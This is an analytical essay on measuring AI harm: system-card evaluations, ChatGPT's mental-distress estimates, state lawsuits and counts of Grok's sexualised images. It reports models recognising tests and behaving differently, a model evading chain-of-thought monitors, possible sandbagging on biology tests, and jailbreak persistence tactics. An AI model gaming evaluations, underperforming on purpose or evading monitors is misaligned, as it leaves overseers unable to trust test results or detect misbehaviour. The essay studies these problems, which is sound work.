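OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model solved the firm's 15 hardest challenges. Five other tests covered AI research tasks, such as diagnosing a failed experiment or cutting the time needed to train a small language model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes these tests and considers them good enough only when combined with experience from internal use.

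Some of these results led OpenAI to conclude that both models had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and to tighten its restrictions.

In the second group, OpenAI found that both models were initially worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and then adjusted what the models refuse. The restrictions reduce the help available to some defenders as well as to attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

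OpenAI describes how it monitored its staff's use of the models before public release. That monitoring could have produced figures for the third group, such as unauthorised actions per thousand tasks, but the main results do not include such a rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has 27 sections or groups of sections on tests before its chapter on dangerous capabilities. Judging by their titles, 14 concern the model's behaviour and 11 concern safeguards. The other two draw on records of use. One covers factual errors in cases that users had flagged, and the other is a simulation based on the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. None of the 27 is about a social outcome. The two health sections come closest, but one is a benchmark and the other uses simulated users, so neither can show whether anyone became healthier.

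Claims of benefit also rest on proxies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of long professional tasks. A higher score may well mean more useful work, but it doesn't measure what happens in offices, where people have to check the results and act on them.

### Why a test score may not predict harm

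Test prompts are artificial, and scores can depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, using special software called a "Provider Adapter" harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, but safety tests have the same weakness. A business may give the model different instructions and tools from those in the test, and the model may then behave differently.

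Developers can make tests more realistic by using requests from real users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than an earlier model to "challenging requests drawn from production". But OpenAI chose these requests because they were difficult, so the results cannot show how often such requests occur.

That missing number is the base rate, and without it nobody can turn a failure rate into a number of failures. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the difficult prompts in a test, and that people have 100 million conversations with it a day. If one conversation in 10,000 is of the difficult kind, the expected number of harmful answers is

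100,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1% = 100 a day.

If the difficult kind makes up one conversation in 100, the expected number of harmful answers is 10,000 a day. The test score is 1% in both cases. The calculation still covers only harmful answers, which are outputs. To estimate how many people were harmed, a researcher would also have to know how many users believed the answers or acted on them.

Users also adapt. An attacker who fails can rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or try again later. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account first, but a low success rate per attempt still offers much less protection than it seems to. OpenAI partly allows for this by testing jailbreaks that unfold over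 several turns as well as fixed ones, though a test set written before release can't include the tricks users invent afterwards.

Adaptation can also reduce harm, because software makers may fix the flaws that a model is good at exploiting. They have presumably fixed many of the Chrome flaws that OpenAI used, so the 53.5% figure does not estimate how often an attack on an ordinary, updated browser would succeed.

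### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a problem for measurement because developers run tests to predict how models will behave outside them.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in one set of automated tests, much more often than earlier models. It would tell the evaluator that it suspected a test, or refuse to answer. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic's researchers then found and suppressed patterns inside the model linked to concepts such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as its predecessors,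 so awareness of the tests explained only some of its improvement. Anthropic could not rule out that this awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rate of deception in tests.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *b* of real situations, recognises a share *r* of the tests as tests, and never misbehaves in those. The evaluator then observes

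misbehaviour in tests = (1 − *r*) × *b*.

When the evaluator observes a rate of 1%, the true rate is 2% if the model recognised half of the tests and 10% if it recognised nine in ten. The share of tests recognised, *r*, is hard to measure. The simplest method is to count how often the model mentions the test in its answers or written reasoning, but this misses cases where it recognises the test without saying so.

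In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reports that Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, but does not claim to know how much this changed the results. It also reports that in some tests Astra was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The two findings are worse together because developers rely on the written reasoning to detect when a model has recognised a test, and on monitors to catch what the tests missed.

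The bias can also run the other way, since a model might deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities. Researchers call this sandbagging. OpenAI's own tests showed slightly lower scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on some biological tasks, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely explanation is that Astra recognized that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. This is possible, but the evaluators also used different tests, and two other outside assessments gave mixed or weak results. Repeating the test while suppressing the model's recognition of it, as in Anthropic's experiment, would provide better evidence.

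OpenAI cautioned readers about good alignment test results before the GPT-6.2 card came out. On 9 September, six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, it noted in that card's change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The same caution applies to the GPT-6.2 card.

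### Updating a card after release

A system card written for release day cannot include outcomes that have not happened yet, so it would be unfair to fault one for lacking a year of health data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), for example, describes its contents as "pre-deployment evaluations".

But developers can update a card after publishing it, and they already do so for smaller matters. Within days of publishing its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic tidied the footnotes, corrected one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and added links to a separate risk report. The change log in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) lists a single correction about a token limit. OpenAI's September changes were more substantial, since they clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how far readers can trust them. All these edits concerned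 the tests rather than what happened to users.

Reuel and colleagues found that 13% of developers' evaluations in their sample appeared after the model's release, and that these tended to be more thorough. But OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model, when many businesses had presumably already chosen it.

Newer models arrive much faster than that. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The GPT-6.2 card came out 75 days after the Astra card. A developer that waits a year to study a model's effects may describe a product that few people still use.

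The fast pace also weakens the reply about release day, which applies only to the newest model. By 17 November, OpenAI had had 75 days to observe GPT-6 Astra in use. It already compares the new model's test scores with GPT-6 Astra's, and it could have added its record of GPT-6 Astra in use. A useful page on the previous model would give the number of conversations, the prevalence of harmful answers in a random sample, the number of confirmed incidents, and how these compared with what the earlier tests had suggested. The comparison would be valuable even if every number were small, because it would show which tests are worth running.

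OpenAI is well placed to do this because its simulation of Codex traffic was meant to forecast misbehaviour, and a forecast is of little use unless someone compares it with the result. The company could also publish the results on a fixed date, for instance 90 days after each release, so that it could not wait until they looked favourable. California law now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, which would be an obvious place to include a forecast.

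Such an update still could not cover changes in health, learning or income, because they take longer to appear and measuring them requires a comparison group.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's annual transparency index applies a similar idea to whole companies. It has 100 indicators of how a developer builds, releases and monitors its main model, and a company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. One indicator in the first edition was whether the developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labour. Stanford HAI has reported an overall decline in the index, and the latest edition is from December 2025.

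*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average company score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, with 95, so a company evidently can disclose nearly everything on the index's list. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

The index's indicators and the companies it covered both changed in 2025, so the drop of 18 points does not mean that the same companies disclosed a third less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Two of these four were the lowest scorers. The earlier rise is easier to interpret, though the companies changed then too. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, ten developers averaged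 37 in October 2023, and six months later the team scored fourteen developers against the same 100 indicators.

Cooperation may also affect a company's score, because a company that fills in its own report can supply facts that the index team would not have found. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, xAI and Midjourney.

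Companies earn points for downstream impact by disclosing how people use their models and what effects this has. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about these two subjects, along with training data and computing power. The index measures disclosure, not safety or benefit, so a developer could gain points by publishing solid evidence that its product harmed users, and would gain none for benefits until it published evidence of them. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can learn a great deal about its Granite 3.3 model.

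## ChatGPT and mental distress: a developer's estimate of harm among its users

Few AI companies publish a figure for how many of their users are in mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental illness, suicidal planning or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot in a given week.

At least eleven US states have since sued OpenAI over harm to users. Its estimates cannot be used to decide those cases, because it counted people in distress, not people ChatGPT had harmed.

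### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI used three categories. The first row of the table covers psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) and mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy).

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
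| Indicators of suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column converts the percentages into numbers of users, which OpenAI did not provide. Sam Altman had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* put the number at over 1.35 million. The increase comes entirely from the user count, which had reached 900 million. NPR used the old percentage because no newer estimate of these shares appears to be public.

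Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the overlap between those two categories, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they contain the same people, to 2.4 million, if they have nobody in common.

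The yearly total also can't be worked out from a weekly figure. It could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

The same problem looks smaller when measured as a share of messages rather than a share of users. A single worrying conversation counts a user in the weekly total, but that user's questions about recipes and homework still count as harmless messages. If emotionally attached users write as many messages as everyone else, the figures imply that about one in five of their messages shows the attachment (0.03% of messages divided by 0.15% of users).

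The same division does not work for suicide, because OpenAI used different definitions for the two columns. It counted users by explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, but its count of messages also included implicit indicators and thoughts of suicide without a plan. The share of users is better for estimating how many people may need help, and the share of messages is better for judging how often the model has to respond well. A share of 0.05% is still 500,000 in every billion messages.

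### Rare events and false alarms

ChatGPT has 800 million users, too many for clinicians to read their messages, so OpenAI has to rely on an automated detector. Two rates measure a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of other users it correctly leaves unflagged. When a condition is rare, a small change in specificity greatly changes the estimate of how many users have it.

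Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning and a detector has a sensitivity of 90%. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases. The table shows how many of the other 998,500 users it would wrongly flag at two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity of 99.9% | Specificity of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | about 1,000 | about 9,985 |
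| Share of flagged users who are true cases | 57% | 12% |

Nearly nine in ten of the weaker detector's alarms are false, even though both detectors sound excellent. A company that used such a detector to alert parents or emergency contacts would mostly alert them by mistake.

These error rates are per user per week. A detector that checks individual messages can make a mistake on each one. Even if it wrongly flags only one harmless message in 100,000, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week.

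OpenAI explains the difficulty in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease. The company accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. But it did not publish the detector's sensitivity, its specificity or the share of flagged conversations that were real cases. It also did not say whether 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged or an estimate corrected for errors.

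This matters for the headline number. If 0.15% is the raw share, and the detector has the better of the two specificities above, the corrected share is

(0.15% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.06%,

or about 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the detector instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the true cases, the real number is 2.4 million. A raw share of 0.15% would at least rule out the 99% detector, which would flag about 1% of users by mistake alone.

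OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improve, and that later measurements may not be comparable. It reported both an indicator and a denominator, which most developers do not. But outsiders cannot repeat its method, and OpenAI did not name a level at which it would have to act.

### Whether ChatGPT's answers improved

OpenAI published the estimates with an account of how its update of 3 October 2025 had improved GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating the models' answers, and giving general advice. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries.

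| | Fall in poor answers in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in poor answers to hard cases, rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers in an automated test of hard cases, GPT-5 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

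OpenAI's main claim is that poor answers in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80%. These are relative falls, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A fall of 65% could mean that poor answers went from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a poor answer. OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good answer, trained the model to meet them and then used them to grade it.

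The clinicians are a better check, though they worked with OpenAI and so cannot count as third-party evaluators. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so the first two columns do not contradict each other. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which is modest for a yes-or-no question, since two coin tosses would match half the time. OpenAI did not report how often clinicians agreed that a user was at risk.

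The automated test exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and ran the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance on the August model only afterwards. An older model will naturally score poorly on cases chosen because it or related models failed them. The addendum also warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 News missed this when it reported that OpenAI had admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The 9% is the share of unacceptable answers in the test of especially hard conversations about suicide and self-harm.

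OpenAI has since published more test results, but they are about the model, not users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs over from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's own tests, these summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran over several conversations, but the company again gave no starting rate.

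OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is more revealing because it includes a bad result. In long conversations with simulated users about self-harm, the share of ChatGPT's messages that were unsafe tripled, from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it in August. OpenAI reported that it saw no such increase when it tried the model on real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Either the simulated users were unrealistic, or the measurements on real users were not sensitive enough to detect the change. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, though it may not have regained the June model's level.

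Only one of these later documents comes close to giving an absolute rate of bad answers in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took a broadly representative sample of real conversations, had the new model rewrite the final answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated, for instance, that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. Still, the same method could produce a rate of unsafe answers about suicide, with a denominator readers can understand.

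### Distress, poor answers and harm

Three quantities are easily confused but can change independently: how many users are in distress, how often the model answers them badly, and how much harm the model causes. A user in despair may receive an excellent answer. A poor answer may do no harm because the user ignores it. An answer that every clinician would approve may still leave a user worse off if the conversation replaced a call to a friend.

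OpenAI estimated the first quantity directly and reported changes in the second. It did not estimate the third, which is the only one that requires a counterfactual.

The first quantity is little help in estimating the third, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, without ChatGPT, ten in every 100,000 people would die by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 800 deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent 800. OpenAI could report 0.15% in both cases.

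The same difficulty arises in the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. Her family, her closest friend and her human therapist did not know how bad things were. Her mother gave NPR the record of the conversations, nearly 1,800 pages long. A clinician could grade every answer ChatGPT gave, but nobody can know whether, without ChatGPT, she would have told her therapist or told no one.

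Experiments can answer the question for groups of people. The most relevant is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and in more detail in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers registered their questions and hypotheses in advance and paid each participant $100. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, each combining one type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5, and how much participants socialised with other people.

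Voice chatbots at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce dependence. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

That last result is the weakest evidence of harm, though it received a lot of attention. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The researchers note that loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. They also cite earlier work in which even short-term use reduced loneliness and chatbots may have helped to prevent suicide, so the effect could be helpful or harmful.

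The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could only compare different ways of using ChatGPT. It was also far too small to study the emergencies in OpenAI's estimates. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a group of 981 ordinary users would include one or two such people that week. Researchers would need many more participants, or would have to recruit people already at high risk and protect them during the study.

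More recent figures are mostly about use. NPR cites a survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, and a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that found as many as one in five teenagers and young adults did the same. Such widespread use makes it more urgent to know how many users are harmed, but these figures don't help estimate that.

### Evidence from the courts

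Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's logs, so lawsuits have become an important source of information. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety risks. In its complaint, the state accused the company and Altman of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, citing the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian and a shooting at Florida State University (Los Angeles Times, *'People are getting hurt'*, 2026).

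Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical, so these are not eight independent investigations. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on 17 November, as Konnath reported in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (2026). California's separate suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July.

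The eight states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI designed it to be agreeable in ways that make people depend on it. They want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and changes to the product, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has found the allegations to be true.

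The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. To prove deception, they need to show what the company claimed and what it knew. They could win without an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed. If they lost, that would not show that ChatGPT harmed no one.

Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of cases. Many of those in California are now part of one coordinated proceeding, and four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states. These cases can include whole conversations and a detailed history of the person, which prevalence figures do not. But lawyers choose cases they hope to win, and most people who come to harm, or who get help, never sue, so the number of lawsuits can't be used to calculate a rate of harm among users.

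Legal proceedings can also force a company to hand over internal records. By June 2026, several states had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the safety of its users, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The public may never see the records, because companies often settle and courts can keep sensitive material confidential.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. Before the states sued, the company had asked the public, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), to reserve judgment on the private cases because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. That request is fair, but OpenAI holds many of the missing facts.

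According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, the incidents the states allege may all have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

### Test accounts

Outsiders can investigate the current version by opening accounts and posing as users. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, did this with ChatGPT for Teens in autumn 2026, creating more than a dozen accounts and testing over 4,000 prompts. Mint's *Is OpenAI's 'ChatGPT For Teens' Unsafe?* reports that no parent's account received an alert within an hour, even after explicit disclosures of a crisis. ChatGPT also referred users to crisis hotlines less often than before the teen version came out.

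OpenAI objected that the tests did not "accurately reflect" how the safeguards work. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Notifications arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reported.

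This disagreement should be easy to resolve. Common Sense Media could repeat the test with accounts linked a week in advance, or OpenAI could publish the time at which each account became active. Until then, the test is reasonable evidence of slow alerts but weak evidence about how many real families miss one, because it used a dozen invented teenagers rather than a sample of the millions of real ones.

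OpenAI released its own first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on the same day. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row. In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many conversations end within five minutes anyway, and it gave no figure for similar conversations without a reminder.

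### What data access would settle

Outside researchers would need different data for each of the three quantities. To check the estimate of distress, independent clinicians would have to label a sample of conversations, including some that the detector had not flagged. Missed cases would be hard to find. In the earlier example with the better detector, only about one unflagged user in 6,650 is a missed case, so clinicians might find only one or two by reading the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users. They could save time by sampling more of the conversations that the detector almost flagged, as long as they also chose some at random.

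To show how often ChatGPT answers poorly in sensitive conversations, OpenAI would only have to publish the absolute rate of poor answers in a random sample of them, by model version, with outside clinicians checking the grades. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists similar gaps in the information about teenagers, including how long alerts take to reach parents, how often the system fails to send one, and how well OpenAI recognises teenagers who log out or give a false age.

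Harm is much harder to measure, but OpenAI already has some of the tools. It tests new models on real users before a full release. If it randomly assigned users to the old or new model, researchers could survey both groups some months later about loneliness, self-harm and medical care, and link the answers to health records with consent. It would be wrong to withhold a model known to be safer from people in danger, but a gradual release temporarily creates a comparison group anyway. OpenAI could also show break reminders to a random half of eligible users and compare what the two halves do next.

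Such experiments would show whether one version of ChatGPT is better for people than another. Researchers would also need a group that agreed to stop using ChatGPT, or to use it much less, for several months to learn whether people are better off with it than without it. An average effect still could not establish what caused a particular death. To determine that, a court would need the complete conversations, any internal warnings they triggered, and evidence about the rest of the person's life.

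OpenAI has good reason to keep conversations private, but it can still publish totals. Researchers can already download aggregated ChatGPT usage data through the OpenAI Signals programme, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* explains. The company could add a monthly table of the three distress categories to Signals, along with the detector's error rates.

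## Grok's sexualised images: harm counted by outsiders

OpenAI based its estimates of distress on private logs, which outsiders can't check. The images Grok made in the winter of 2025–26 appeared in public posts, so researchers and journalists could collect and count them. Grok is the chatbot of xAI (now SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok's account to "put her in a bikini", and the account would publicly post the altered picture.

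### How X responded

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people grew throughout December 2025. On 28 December, Grok posted a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Grok then apologised, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that a user had prompted the apology and that xAI itself had been silent for days.

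On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, puts Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 images of the previous nine days.

By 3 January, Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026). Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 8 January, X limited the account's image creation to paying users. On 14 January, the company announced that it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including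 for paying users (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half around New Year to below 10% by 13–14 January. The restrictions probably explain much of the fall, though public outrage may also have deterred some users. Grok still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits on request, and its separate app and website kept producing sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted.

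### Three counts

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published for AI Forensics on 5 January, gave the first large count of Grok's sexualised images. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online hate and disinformation, published counts on 22 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's results table.

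| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Period | 25 December – 1 January | 1–7 January | 29 December – 8 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
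| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

All three teams used AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to label whether each image showed a person and, if so, the person's apparent age, gender and state of dress, and confirmed the main fractions by hand on 100 images. The Times used one model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and checked every image of a child by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber.

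The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million are consistent, because the Times counted only women and deliberately erred on the low side. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. The CCDH's total averages roughly 11,400 an hour over eleven days. The counts depend heavily on the definitions used, but all of them are very large.

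Bouchaud found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily undressed. Among these he found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The CCDH, which covered a later period and used a broader definition, found 101 sexualised images of children, or 0.5% of its sample. It also estimated that Grok had made about 9,900 sexualised cartoon-style images of children, which it counted separately.

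### From 101 images to 23,000

The CCDH drew its sample at random from about 4.62 million images that Grok had posted. To estimate a total, it multiplied the share in the sample by the number of images posted:

4,620,000 × 12,995/20,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

4,620,000 × 101/20,000 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children.

A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is

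1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The table applies this formula to the CCDH's sample.

| | Found in sample | Estimated total | 95% range | Margin as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 3.0 million | 2.97–3.03 million | 1% |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 23,300 | 18,800–27,900 | 19% |

The margin of error for children is smaller (about 4,500 images, compared with 31,000) but nearly twenty times larger as a share of the estimate. For a rare category, the margin as a share of the estimate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases found, however many other images the researchers looked at. Halving that margin would have taken a sample of 80,000 images.

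Press reports often dropped this uncertainty. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported a sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, but the sample is consistent with anything from one every 34 seconds to one every 51 seconds. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites "at least 23,000" such images, which presents the middle of the range as its minimum.

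Bouchaud was right not to estimate a total. He collected his images without filtering for content, but he did not draw them at random from a complete list, so the formula does not apply.

### Errors that a larger sample can't fix

The formula assumes that every image is labelled correctly, but the CCDH's classifier had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong in the category) with recall (the share of images in the category that the classifier flags). If the score applies to the sexualised label, the true total could range from about 2.7 million (if all the errors were false alarms) to about 3.3 million (if they were all misses). Labelling errors could therefore shift the total by 300,000 images in either direction, ten times the sampling margin, and examining more images with the same classifier would not reduce this error.

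Age is harder to judge than clothing. In Bouchaud's data, half of the women appeared to be younger than 22.5, but only 2% of all images showed anyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, so about a third of the images must have shown women who looked between 19 and 22. If Gemini had overestimated the age of one in ten of these women by a few years, the true share of minors would be more than double the 2%. The CCDH's manual check kept only people who were clearly minors. It removed adults whom the classifier had mistaken for children but did not catch children mistaken for adults, so its figure of 101 is more likely to be too low than too high.

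An image alone does not show whether the person in it consented. The CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts and had not determined consent, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would fit the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless describes all 3 million images as "non-consensual" in an AI-generated summary, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

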